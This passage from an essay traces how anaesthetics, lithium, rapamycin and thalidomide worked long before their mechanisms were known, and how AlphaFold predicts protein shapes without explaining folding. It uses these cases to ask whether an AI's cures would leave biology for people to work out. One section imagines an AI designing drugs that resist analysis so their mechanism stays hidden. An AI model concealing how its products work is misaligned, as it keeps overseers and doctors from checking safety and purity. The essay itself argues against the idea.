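Most attention has since gone to ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through a nerve cell's membrane. The leading candidate is the GABA-A receptor, which lets in chloride and so makes the cell less likely to fire. *General anesthetic modulation of a pentameric ligand-gated ion channel explored with simulations* (May 2026) describes the receptor's family of channels as the main target of general anaesthetics.

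But the choice of GABA-A is still disputed. In January 2026, *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* compared the concentrations at which anaesthetics affect different receptors. Propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, reaches half its full effect on the usual GABA-A receptor at 5.4 micromolar, but needs only 3.1 micromolar at a receptor for another signalling chemical, acetylcholine. Halothane and isoflurane are also most potent at that receptor. This doesn't show that anaesthetics work through acetylcholine, because the protein a drug affects most easily may have little to do with unconsciousness. Čižmáriková and colleagues say there is still no final agreement, and mention a recent hypothesis that membrane fats play a part after all. Even a complete list of the proteins wouldn't explain how the drugs' effects on them make a person unconscious.

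Lithium is even harder to explain, because it is a simple charged atom that interferes with many processes at once. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, a review from December 2025, assesses two theories that its author's laboratory had worked on. In the 1980s the laboratory found that lithium blocks a patient's normal production of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside cells, in response to adrenaline. The author now doubts that this is the main mechanism, because a drug aimed more precisely at cyclic AMP should then work too, and nobody has managed to make one. The lack of such a drug is some evidence against the theory, though a precise drug can fail for many other reasons.

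The other theory dominated research for two decades. Cells use a sugar-like substance called inositol for signalling and then recycle it. Lithium inhibits one of the recycling enzymes at about the concentration found in patients' blood. The busiest nerve cells would run short of inositol first, which would explain how lithium could calm an overactive brain without sedating all of it. More recent accounts, such as *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder* from July 2026, combine inositol with an enzyme called GSK-3 and describe several converging effects rather than a single target.

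Without a known mechanism, doctors can't tell in advance whom lithium will help, so for now psychiatrists prescribe it and wait to see whether it works. Only about a third of patients do very well on it, according to Mosbah, Ghabi and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Glycogen Synthase Kinase-3β (GSK3β)* reviews the evidence on whether GSK-3 could be used to identify these patients.

### What regulators require

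The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug without knowing how it works. It examines whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the manufacturer can make the drug to a consistent standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Since 1962 American law has required well-controlled trials as proof that a drug works. It has never required an explanation of how, though a company with a well-understood drug may be able to shorten or skip the middle stage of trials, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. The label has a section on mechanism, where the company can say that it doesn't know. The label of dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug approved in 2009, gives its mechanism as "unknown".

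It's hard to say how many drugs are like this. Pharmacologists used to repeat that 7% of approved drugs have no known target, meaning the molecule in the body that the drug acts on, and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) checked how many drugs have no known target. They began with 1,382 approved drugs in a standard database, 127 of which had no target listed. Setting aside those that the question didn't fit, such as diagnostic agents, left 78. They used software that compares a drug's chemical structure with those of compounds whose targets are known, and then searched the literature. Usually someone had already published a plausible target that the database had missed. That left 13 drugs without one, about 1% of the original 1,382.

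*A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) later assigned targets to 1,578 of 1,669 drugs, leaving about 5% without one. The two counts include different kinds of drug, so the rise doesn't mean that knowledge was lost.

Both figures overstate how well medicine is understood. Metformin, which millions of people take for diabetes, was among the drugs that Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues couldn't assign to a target. They also warn that identifying a drug's target is not enough to establish its mechanism. To explain the drug's effect, you also need to know how the protein it binds to affects the rest of the body.

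For *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs* (2013), Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez read the labels of 902 drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012. The labels gave a known mechanism for 68% of conventional drugs and 85% of biologics, which are medicines, such as antibodies, made with living cells. The figure was 93% for drugs against infections, but only 20% for drugs that act on the nervous system and under 4% for the group that includes antidepressants and stimulants. These figures probably understate what scientists know, because companies word their labels cautiously and Araujo and colleagues counted hypothesized mechanisms separately from known ones.

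Even so, the contrast between infections and the brain is too large to be only a matter of wording. That is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to treat mental illness and leave the study of the mind to human researchers, since psychiatrists already treat much mental illness without knowing how their drugs work.

### Why people have found only scattered treatments this way

Cade arrived at lithium by testing a guess on guinea pigs and then on ten patients, and we remember his method because it worked. Nobody counted the guesses that failed or the patients they harmed. Chemists also found the anaesthetic etomidate by luck, while looking for antifungal drugs.

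Companies now routinely search for drugs without first knowing how they would work. In a phenotypic screen, researchers test many compounds on cells, tissues or animals without choosing a target beforehand. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of first-in-class drugs, the first of their kind to reach patients, came from such screens.

Finding treatments this way depends on seeing quickly whether they work. Morton's audience knew within minutes, and Cade knew within days or weeks. People might have to start taking a drug that prevents dementia twenty years before their symptoms would have appeared, so a researcher testing compounds at random would die before finding one that worked. To get an answer sooner, researchers have to measure something earlier in the disease, and they need a theory of the disease to choose what to measure.

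Drugs aimed at a known cause also do better in trials. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched drug programmes with human genetic data. A programme had genetic support if variation in the gene for the drug's target was linked to the disease the drug was meant to treat, or to a very similar one. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first clinical trials to the market. About 10% of all programmes succeed, so the chance of success is very roughly one in four with support and one in eleven without.

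This result shows that a drug has better odds if it acts on a cause of the disease, whether or not anyone knows that it does. It doesn't quite show that understanding helps, because Minikel and colleagues left out drugs with no human target and so didn't compare explained drugs with unexplained ones. Geneticists also found most of the supporting evidence after the drug programme had begun, so the developers usually couldn't have used it. An AI that found cures by blind search would therefore tend to end up with drugs that act on causes, and each one would give biologists a clue.

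Minikel and colleagues also suspect that genetic support matters most for drugs that change the course of a disease rather than relieve its symptoms. Their evidence is indirect. Genetic support was rarer for the targets of drugs that doctors use against many different conditions, such as pain and inflammation. If they are right, the two examples here fit the pattern, since anaesthetics don't cure disease and lithium controls an illness that usually returns when the patient stops taking it.

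### Side effects

Clinical trials are poor at finding rare or slow harms. According to MedShadow's *Many New Drugs Experience Postmarket Safety Issues*, 32% of the 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later prompted a safety warning or a withdrawal. Most of the main trials behind such approvals enrolled fewer than 1,000 people and followed them for six months or less. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including even one case.

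Combinations of drugs are even harder to test, because a list of 1,500 drugs contains more than a million pairs and nobody can run a trial of each. Pharmacologists predict most interactions from what they know about how the body handles each drug. The appetite suppressant fen-phen damaged patients' heart valves because the body turned one of its ingredients into a substance that activates a particular serotonin receptor. Companies now know about that receptor, so they can test new drugs against it before any patient takes them.

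But a doctor can often prevent harm without knowing why the drug helps. The liver breaks down about a fifth of the halothane a patient inhales, and in rare cases the products set off a severe hepatitis. The body breaks down only about 0.2% of isoflurane, which is one reason it was safer. Chemists could work that out without a theory of consciousness. Likewise, the kidneys treat lithium much as they treat sodium, so doctors warn patients about low-salt diets and certain diuretics. That warning doesn't depend on knowing how lithium treats mania. Araujo and colleagues found no significant difference between drugs withdrawn for safety reasons and other drugs in how often the mechanism was known. Few drugs are withdrawn, so this is a weak test, but it suggests that a known mechanism on the label does not guarantee safety.

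So to make its cures safe, an AI would need to know a great deal of physiology, including how the liver, kidneys, heart and unborn child respond to each drug. It might need to know much less of the biology that explains why the drug works.

### Simulated trials

With current methods, unexplained cures will probably remain scattered. They are most likely where results show quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse, and least likely for slow diseases that need treatment long before the patient feels ill.

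A superintelligence that could simulate clinical trials would avoid most of these limits. It could test millions of compounds and every pair of drugs on simulated patients, and follow those patients for simulated decades, without harming anyone. Treatments that no person can explain might then exist for nearly all diseases.

The AI itself would probably understand much of biology, though. To predict what a new kind of compound will do to a body, a simulation has to get the responses of proteins, cells and organs right, and the AI would have to do this for every disease. A shortcut learned from old drugs might fail on a disease that nobody has ever treated. The Meyer–Overton rule, which contains no biology, predicted the dose of desflurane from two numbers, but it also wrongly predicts that some oily compounds will put people to sleep. To avoid such errors, the AI could either learn the causes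 or check its predictions on real tissue and real patients, which would bring back some of the delay and danger.

In that case, whether the biology was still left for people to discover would depend on how much the AI's drugs revealed about their mechanisms. Anaesthetics revealed very little. Surgeons had used them for 138 years when Franks and Lieb published their work on luciferase. Biologists have worked backwards from some other drugs to their mechanisms much faster.

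## Rapamycin, a drug that revealed how cells control growth

Doctors give rapamycin to kidney transplant patients to keep their immune systems from rejecting the new organ. The drug comes from a bacterium found in the soil of Easter Island, and for years after its discovery nobody knew how it worked. Once biologists began looking in earnest, they took about five years to find its target, a protein that controls growth in organisms from yeast to people. If a superintelligence provided a cure without an explanation, biologists might be able to use it as a research tool in the same way.

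### From Easter Island to the family freezer

In November 1964 a Canadian expedition of about 40 doctors and scientists sailed from Halifax for Easter Island, also called Rapa Nui, as *The Long Scientific Journey of Sirolimus (Rapamycin)* recounts. They wanted to study the islanders before a planned airport ended their isolation. The microbiologist Georges Nógrády divided the island into 64 squares, took soil from each and later gave samples to many scientists, according to *mTOR signaling networks* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Some samples reached Ayerst, a drug company in Montreal, where Surendra Sehgal's team grew microbes from the soil and tested the chemicals they made. One bacterium produced a compound that stopped fungi from growing. The team named the compound rapamycin and first published on it in 1975.

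Over the next decade researchers worked out the molecule's structure and found that it also suppressed the immune system and slowed tumours. But Ayerst lost interest, and in 1983, according to Tatke's *Man of Culture*, it closed its Montreal laboratory and ordered staff to destroy compounds it saw no future for. Sehgal made one last batch, took it home and moved it to New Jersey in the family freezer, inside an ice-cream container marked "DO NOT EAT". The batch stayed in the freezer until 1989, when new managers let him restart the work.

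### Yeast that survived the drug

That same year Joseph Heitman took leave from medical school to join Michael Hall's laboratory in Basel. *On the Discovery of TOR As the Target of Rapamycin* (Heitman, 2015) explains why the laboratory studied transplant drugs in baker's yeast. Soil microbes make rapamycin and two other transplant drugs, cyclosporin and FK506, probably to inhibit their competitors, so the drugs should have targets in fungi such as yeast. If human immune cells contain the same target proteins, experiments in yeast could show how the drugs work in patients.

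In this method, researchers spread a huge number of yeast cells on a dish that contains the drug. Almost all stop growing, but a few keep growing because they happen to have a rare mutation. The mutation has probably changed a protein that the drug needs in order to work, so finding the mutated gene identifies the protein.

*Experimental Approaches in Delineating mTOR Signaling* describes 18 of these mutants. The researchers crossed them with ordinary yeast to produce cells with one normal and one mutated copy of the gene. For 15 of the mutations, rapamycin again stopped these cells from growing, as expected if the mutant had lost a protein that the drug needs to work, since the normal copy of the gene still supplies it. The other three mutations still gave some resistance, at least at higher temperatures. This fits a change in the drug's target, because a cell can keep growing with an altered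 target that the drug can't bind.

Rapamycin needs the protein FKBP12 to stop yeast from growing. Biochemists already knew that the drug binds to FKBP12 and inhibits it. Heitman, Movva and Hall (1991), in *Targets for cell cycle arrest by the immunosuppressant rapamycin in yeast*, reported that yeast with no FKBP12 was alive and fully resistant to the drug. They concluded that yeast stops growing because the complex of rapamycin and FKBP12 is toxic, not because the cells lack working FKBP12. FK506 also protected yeast from rapamycin, presumably by occupying FKBP12 first.

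The pair had to act on something else. The team used the remaining mutants to find two unknown genes, which they named *TOR1* and *TOR2*, for "target of rapamycin". *Insights from yeast into whether the rapamycin inhibition of heat shock transcription* summarizes later work that traced the resistance to a change in a single amino acid where the pair attaches to the TOR protein.

### Fishing for the human protein

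Nobody yet knew whether people had a TOR protein. To find out, biochemists used FKBP12 as bait. They fixed it to a solid material, added rapamycin, poured in proteins from ground-up tissue and washed away whatever didn't stick. Then they repeated the experiment without rapamycin. A protein that sticks only when the drug is present is probably its target. *Isolation of a protein target of the FKBP12-rapamycin complex in mammalian cells* (1995) reports finding such a protein in rat brains and mouse immune-cell tumours.

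*RAFT1* (1994) had described such a protein six months earlier. Its discoverers, who included the PhD student David Sabatini, read part of the protein's amino-acid sequence and used it to find the gene. The protein was 43% identical to yeast TOR2 and 39% identical to TOR1, a close match for species whose last common ancestor lived about a billion years ago. Several other laboratories found the same protein at about the same time (Zhang and colleagues count four laboratories in total, and Heitman counts five). They gave it different names, of which mTOR, for "mammalian target of rapamycin", became the standard one.

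### What mTOR turned out to control

mTOR is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins and so changes what they do. When a cell has plenty of amino acids and sugar, mTOR is active and the cell makes proteins and fats and grows. When food runs short, mTOR becomes less active and the cell breaks down some of its own parts for reuse. Rapamycin blocks mTOR, so a well-fed cell behaves as though it were starving. Immune cells that would have multiplied and attacked a new kidney fail to do so.

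Worms, flies and plants have much the same system, according to *Growth and aging*. Sabatini (2017), in *Twenty-five years of mTOR*, writes that until a few decades ago nobody knew how animals match their growth to their food supply, and that they do so mainly through the mTOR pathway. The pathway also plays a part in ageing, and mice that eat rapamycin live longer. Fewer than a dozen papers on the drug appeared in the ten years after its discovery. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers now publish more than 5,000 a year on TOR, rapamycin and related drugs.

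So a single molecule led biologists to the answer to a very basic question, but they still have a lot to work out. *The histone H2B Arg95 residue efficiently recruits the transcription factor Spt16* notes that even in yeast, after many years of research, it is unclear exactly how rapamycin stops cell division.

Rapamycin is an imperfect model for an AI's cure for two reasons. American regulators approved it in 1999, five years after the discovery of mTOR, so patients weren't relying on it while it was unexplained. They were relying on cyclosporin, another unexplained drug, and that mystery drew Heitman to the subject. Rapamycin also came before the discovery of its target, which is unusual. *The Target of Rapamycin and Mechanisms of Cell Growth* points out that researchers normally discover a kinase and then develop a drug to block it. Most drugs developed that way teach biologists much less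 than rapamycin did.

### Thalidomide and cereblon

Thalidomide was widely used long before anyone could explain how it worked. Pregnant women took it for nausea from 1957 to 1962, and *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family* reports more than 10,000 cases of birth defects in over 46 countries. Doctors later found that it helps with a complication of leprosy and with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Researchers had theories about the birth defects, such as that the drug stops blood vessels from forming in the limbs. But *Thalidomide interaction with inflammation in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* explains that these theories didn't identify the molecule thalidomide acts on.

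*Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* describes how a Japanese group found the drug's target in 2010. They attached thalidomide to tiny beads and collected two proteins that stuck to it, cereblon and DDB1. Nobody knew what cereblon did, but DDB1 was known to be part of the machinery that tags unwanted proteins for destruction, which suggested that cereblon was too. The group then made a version of cereblon that thalidomide can't bind. When zebrafish and chick embryos produced a lot of this version, thalidomide no longer deformed them.

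Thalidomide makes cereblon tag proteins that it normally wouldn't. Chemists have since designed drugs that use this effect, as Ito, Yamaguchi and Handa (2021) explain in *Exploiting ubiquitin ligase cereblon as a target for small-molecule compounds*. These drugs can make a cell destroy a harmful protein, whereas an ordinary drug would only block it. One of them, iberdomide, won US approval for multiple myeloma in August 2026. In the trial, 41% of patients on the iberdomide combination reached a complete response with no detectable cancer cells, compared with 21% on the comparison treatment, according to AACR's *First-in-class Drug Iberdomide Approved for Multiple Myeloma*.

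Chemists have also made two-headed molecules called PROTACs. One head grips the protein they want to remove, and the other grips the tagging machinery. AACR's *First-in-class Protein Degrader Approved for ESR1-mutated Breast Cancer* reports the first approval of a PROTAC for cancer, in May 2026. The drug, vepdegestrant, makes tumour cells destroy their oestrogen receptors. It held the cancer back for a median of 5 months, compared with 2.1 months for an existing drug.

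### How long a drug's target stays unknown

It took 53 years to find thalidomide's target and 19 to find rapamycin's, but rapamycin spent much of that time in a freezer. Heitman and his colleagues found the *TOR* genes only about two years after their first experiments.

Researchers can now work out how a drug acts even faster. In 2025 a team at McMaster University and MIT described enterololin, an antibiotic that attacks gut bacteria linked to Crohn's disease. They had found it by screening 10,747 molecules, according to AMR Insights' *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* (2025), so at first they didn't know how it worked. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, they used DiffDock, an AI model that predicts how small molecules fit into proteins. Within 100 seconds it predicted that enterololin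 binds to a group of proteins called LolCDE, which moves fatty proteins around the bacterial cell. The team then evolved resistant bacteria, much as Heitman had collected resistant yeast, and found mutations in the genes for LolCDE. McMaster University says the whole investigation took six months and cost $60,000, compared with up to two years and about $2 million for a thorough study by older methods.

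Biologists also no longer have to wait for a lucky mutation. In a gene-by-gene screen, they build a mixed population of cells in which each cell makes too much or too little of one protein. They then add the drug and see which cells grow best. A cell with extra copies of the drug's target can usually withstand a higher dose, so it outgrows its neighbours. *Targeted, genome-scale overexpression in Proteobacteria* tested a new version of this screen on two antibiotics with known targets, and the screen identified the right gene for both.

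A laboratory would probably need six months to two years to find the target of a new antibiotic that has one main target. Drugs for human diseases will often take longer, perhaps a few years, because human cells have about five times as many genes as *E. coli* and a drug may act on only one kind of tissue. These estimates are based mostly on successes, since teams that fail to find a target seldom publish, and some drugs, such as lithium, go unexplained for decades.

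### Could a cure be designed to reveal little?

An AI that wanted to leave the biology to people could try to make its cures hard to interpret, for example by designing drugs that act weakly on many proteins at once. No single mutation would then make a cell resistant, and the proteins would wash off the bait because none binds the drug tightly. Drug designers already have a medical reason to hit several targets. Many AI-designed antimicrobial peptides do this in bacteria, which makes resistance less likely, according to *AI-Facilitated Discovery of Microbiome-Originated Antimicrobial Peptides*. So a superintelligence might produce drugs that are hard to interpret without trying to hide anything.

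It would still be hard to stop biologists from working out how a drug works. Thalidomide has so many effects that researchers first thought it had many targets, but cereblon, a protein it binds, turned out to explain a good deal of what it does. Cereblon may not explain everything. *Antiangiogenic Activity and in Silico Cereblon Binding Analysis of Novel Thalidomide Analogs* tested 27 related compounds and found that some that block the growth of blood vessels probably don't bind cereblon.

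The AI could also make a drug that resists analysis, perhaps one that breaks down when anyone removes it from its sealed injector. That would hide the molecule, but not the changes it causes in the patient. Doctors can take blood and tissue before and after treatment and measure thousands of proteins in each sample. Biologists might even learn from what the AI avoided, much as outside cryptographers inferred hidden knowledge from a published cipher. For example, if all its drugs avoided one protein, biologists would look for the reason.

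A better approach would be to use biology that people already understand. Doctors had aimed breast cancer drugs at the oestrogen receptor for decades before vepdegestrant, so they learn little from its success about what causes the disease. An AI with several equally good cures could pick the one with the most familiar target and explain it fully. This wouldn't work for a disease like Alzheimer's if every effective treatment depends on something that nobody has discovered.

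Deliberately hiding how drugs work would also make them more dangerous. *Cereblon-Based Small-Molecule Compounds to Control Neural Stem Cell Proliferation in Regenerative Medicine* notes that thalidomide deforms the limbs of human and rabbit embryos but not those of rodents. A company that tested it only on rats could therefore have missed the danger. Anyone who knows that thalidomide binds to cereblon can check whether a new drug does too before a pregnant woman takes it. Without that knowledge, doctors have to wait for injuries to learn of the danger. Knowing the target hasn't removed the danger, though, and iberdomide still carries a boxed warning about harm to the fetus.

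A drug that couldn't be chemically analyzed would be worse, because inspectors couldn't check a batch for contamination or tell a real dose from a fake. Patients would also have to trust the AI's motives, because they couldn't tell whether it had hidden the drug's mechanism to leave work for biologists or for a sinister reason. Most regulators would rightly reject the drug in either case.

### Crumbs from the table

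Even if an AI's cures give clues to basic biology, people might doubt that working backwards from them is worthwhile. In *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagines a time when this is all that human scientists do. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, 25 years after anyone last submitted original research. "Metahumans", whose parents chose gene therapy for them as embryos, do the research and share it directly from brain to brain. Translations into human language puzzle even the most brilliant ordinary people. Some human scientists have quit. The rest practise "hermeneutics", deciphering metahuman papers, taking metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and remotely studying a giant collider under the Gobi Desert.

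Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get European steel tools. The editorial replies that humans aren't competing with metahumans, so they lose nothing by being behind. It adds that hermeneutics expands human knowledge just as original research did, and that people may notice uses metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an ordinary adult's mind to the metahuman level.

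We can accept the editor's account. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) finds this kind of science "oddly familiar", and the history of rapamycin supports this. Heitman was interpreting the product of a bacterium, and nobody thinks less of the discovery of TOR because the bacterium made the drug first. The molecule gave biologists a starting point for work that continues today.

The story's title invites a bleaker reading, in which the editor is consoling people who live on scraps. Herche and Kern (2025), in *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, treat it as postcolonial fiction, which suits the comparison with steel tools. On this reading, scientists are troubled that someone else already understands what they are studying. The bacterium had no theory of growth, so when Heitman's mutants survived, the answer was new to everyone. A biologist who explained a superintelligence's drug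 would be the first human to know how it works, and some scientists wouldn't be satisfied with that.

Heidari and Mohseni would have less difficulty with this, because explaining a drug that already works is the kind of research they want funders to support. Rapamycin suggests there would be plenty of this research, since that one drug has kept thousands of people in work for thirty years, and a superintelligence might supply hundreds of drugs. The danger is that biologists would then give the new drugs to another AI, as the enterololin team did, and get the likely target in 100 seconds. To keep that work for themselves, biologists would also have to refrain from using AI to do it.

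## AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures without explaining folding

DiffDock, the model that suggested how enterololin works, is one of many AI tools that predict the shapes of molecules or how they fit together. The most famous is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein structures. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. People often say that AlphaFold solved the protein folding problem. If it did, a tool that people value largely for medicine has already settled one of the basic questions of biology.

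A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape by experiment is much harder. The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the cost of finding one structure at $100,000 or more, and the work can take years.

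### Predicting a shape and explaining how it forms

In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that proteins fold too quickly to find their shapes by trial and error. Many fold in less than a second. If each of the 99 links in a chain of 100 amino acids can take three positions, the chain has 3^99 possible shapes, or about 10^47. Trying them all at 10^13 per second would take about 10^34 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

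Something must therefore guide the chain. A full explanation of folding would include the forces that favour the final shape and the route the chain takes to reach it. You may be able to predict the final shape without knowing either, if you have enough proteins of known shape to learn from. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes structure prediction as one component of the folding problem.

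How a protein folds also matters to doctors. Proteins misfold in Alzheimer's disease and cystic fibrosis, and a picture of the correctly folded protein doesn't show where folding went wrong.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

For decades, researchers tried to calculate a protein's shape from physics. According to *Starting at Go* (2023), by around 2010 it was becoming clear that this wouldn't give atomic accuracy with any computer they were likely to have, and they turned to statistics from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a compensating mutation in the other useful, so over millions of years the two positions tend to change together. By comparing the same protein in thousands of species, researchers can therefore guess which parts touch, even if they are far apart along the chain.

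AlphaFold 2, the version that won the prize, starts by searching databases for related proteins and lining up their sequences. The first part of its neural network works on two tables. One contains the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids, which comes to represent how they sit relative to each other. In each of 48 layers, the network uses each table to update the other. It also compares the pairs in threes, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

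The second part of the network places the amino acids in space. They all start at the same point, and the network moves and turns each one separately without forcing neighbours to stay joined. The chain often breaks along the way, which makes it easier to adjust every region at once. The whole network then runs several more times, with its previous answer as part of the input. The intermediate steps don't show how a protein folds, since no real protein starts as separate amino acids. A conventional physics program corrects the bonds at the end, but Jumper and colleagues found that this didn't make the structures more accurate.

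AlphaFold was tested in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Hill and Stein report that the winners' average rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

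In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and put 365,000 predicted structures online, including almost every human protein. A year later it had covered nearly all known proteins, more than 200 million. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now gives the total as over 260 million. Laboratories had solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins in half a century.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, report that on a standard test it placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38% for DiffDock. When researchers specified where on the protein the molecule binds, AlphaFold 3 placed over 93% correctly, compared with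 about 60% for a traditional physics-based program.

### Did the models learn physics?

AlphaFold may have learned the physics of folding from its examples, or it may only recognize proteins that resemble ones it has seen. The difference matters for the proposal to leave science to people, because a model that had learned the physics would contain the answer to a basic question, even if nobody had yet extracted it.

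The best evidence that AlphaFold learned something like physics comes from *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022). A protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy, so a program with a good enough formula for that energy could, in principle, find the shape from the protein's own sequence, though it would have to search an enormous number of shapes. Roney and Ovchinnikov suspected that AlphaFold had learned a rough version of the formula and needed the sequences of related proteins only to guide its search.

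To test this, they gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and a candidate shape, but no related sequences. They scored each candidate by how confident AlphaFold was in its prediction and how closely the prediction matched the candidate. Across 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the candidates' true accuracy, where 1 would be perfect. Rosetta, a hand-designed energy formula, reached 0.760. But AlphaFold's predictions were poor when it had neither related sequences nor a candidate, so it could recognize good structures that it couldn't find on its own.

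Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean any score that is best near the protein's real shape. Such a score could come from physics or from regularities in the training examples that happen to match physics. To tell which, you need proteins that the two would score differently, much as Franks and Lieb needed a protein without any fat.

Masters and colleagues made up proteins of this kind by altering one called CDK2. It has a pocket that holds ATP, a molecule cells use as fuel, and positively charged amino acids there help to hold ATP's negative charge. They changed all the amino acids that touch the ATP. In one version they replaced every one with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which left almost nothing to hold the ATP. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket.

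They then used four models, including AlphaFold 3, to predict where the ATP would go. With the glycine version, all four placed it in the pocket. With the phenylalanine version, some models shifted it, but two left it entirely inside a pocket that should have been full, and some of the predicted atoms overlapped. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the team tried a protein and drug that weren't, with much the same result. Finally, they disrupted the pockets in 285 complexes and ran them through AlphaFold 3. More than half of the small molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were.

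The models were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues added groups to a sugar that made it fit its pocket less and less well, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out, and another model moved it out after the first change. The team judged what the altered molecules would do from chemical principles, not laboratory measurements. Still, it's hard to believe that half of the molecules would stay in place after every amino acid holding them was gone.

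AlphaFold's predictions for whole proteins also tend to stay the same when the sequence changes. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced amino acids in 200 proteins with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. With 40% of the chain replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. They also tested 15 proteins that do change shape after certain mutations, and AlphaFold 3 missed most of the changes.

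These results don't contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov, who tested natural sequences. Evolution weeds out most proteins that don't fold, and proteins without a stable shape rarely end up in databases of solved structures, so AlphaFold was trained on very few of them. It has probably learned rules that substitute well for physics on natural proteins but fail on proteins that evolution would have discarded. Such rules are good enough for finding the shape of a healthy protein, but less useful to a doctor who wants to know what a patient's mutation has done.

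AlphaFold has left largely open how proteins fold. It did settle, for most practical purposes, what shape a typical natural protein takes, a problem many scientists had spent their careers on.

### What structural biologists did next

Some researchers who worked on prediction took AlphaFold's success hard. After the 2018 contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi, then at Harvard Medical School, wrote a blog post called "What just happened?". He described the existential angst that he and other academics at the contest felt because a newcomer from industry had overtaken them. He called his post on the 2020 contest "It feels like one's child has left home". He went on to lead OpenFold, a project to rebuild AlphaFold 2 in a form that other scientists could retrain and study.

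AlphaFold hasn't put experimenters out of work. Hill and Stein found that laboratories have gone on solving structures at almost the same rate since July 2021, and publishing them in equally good journals. One reason is that they don't fully trust the predictions. Only 6% of structural biologists in a survey by Hill and Stein said they usually or always trust AlphaFold's results, according to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project. They do use it, often as a first draft that helps them interpret their X-ray data. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* reports that, for proteins with no solved relative, the share of projects that began from such a draft rose by 21 percentage points. Hill and Stein suggest that laboratories may also keep solving structures because tenured experts prefer to carry on with the work they trained for.

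There was also plenty left to find out, because most proteins move as they work and many work only in combination with others. In Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), CASP co-founder John Moult says there is "a whole string of these problems" still to solve.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has drawn experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly. For a protein that it covers fully, laboratories deposited 41% more structures after AlphaFold's release. But the extra structures showed already solved proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and those that appeared were closer to familiar ones.

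Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The share of experimental work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling at about the time AlphaFold 2 was released. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. They found the change mainly in papers that cite AlphaFold, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, scientists who had already decided to study a strange protein would have had the most reason to use AlphaFold, so the citations don't show that it changed which proteins anyone chose to study. Mohnen and Gans have the better comparison group, but they measure how AlphaFold shifted work between proteins and can't easily detect an effect on all proteins. We don't yet know which study is right. Neither found that people had run out of structures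 to solve.

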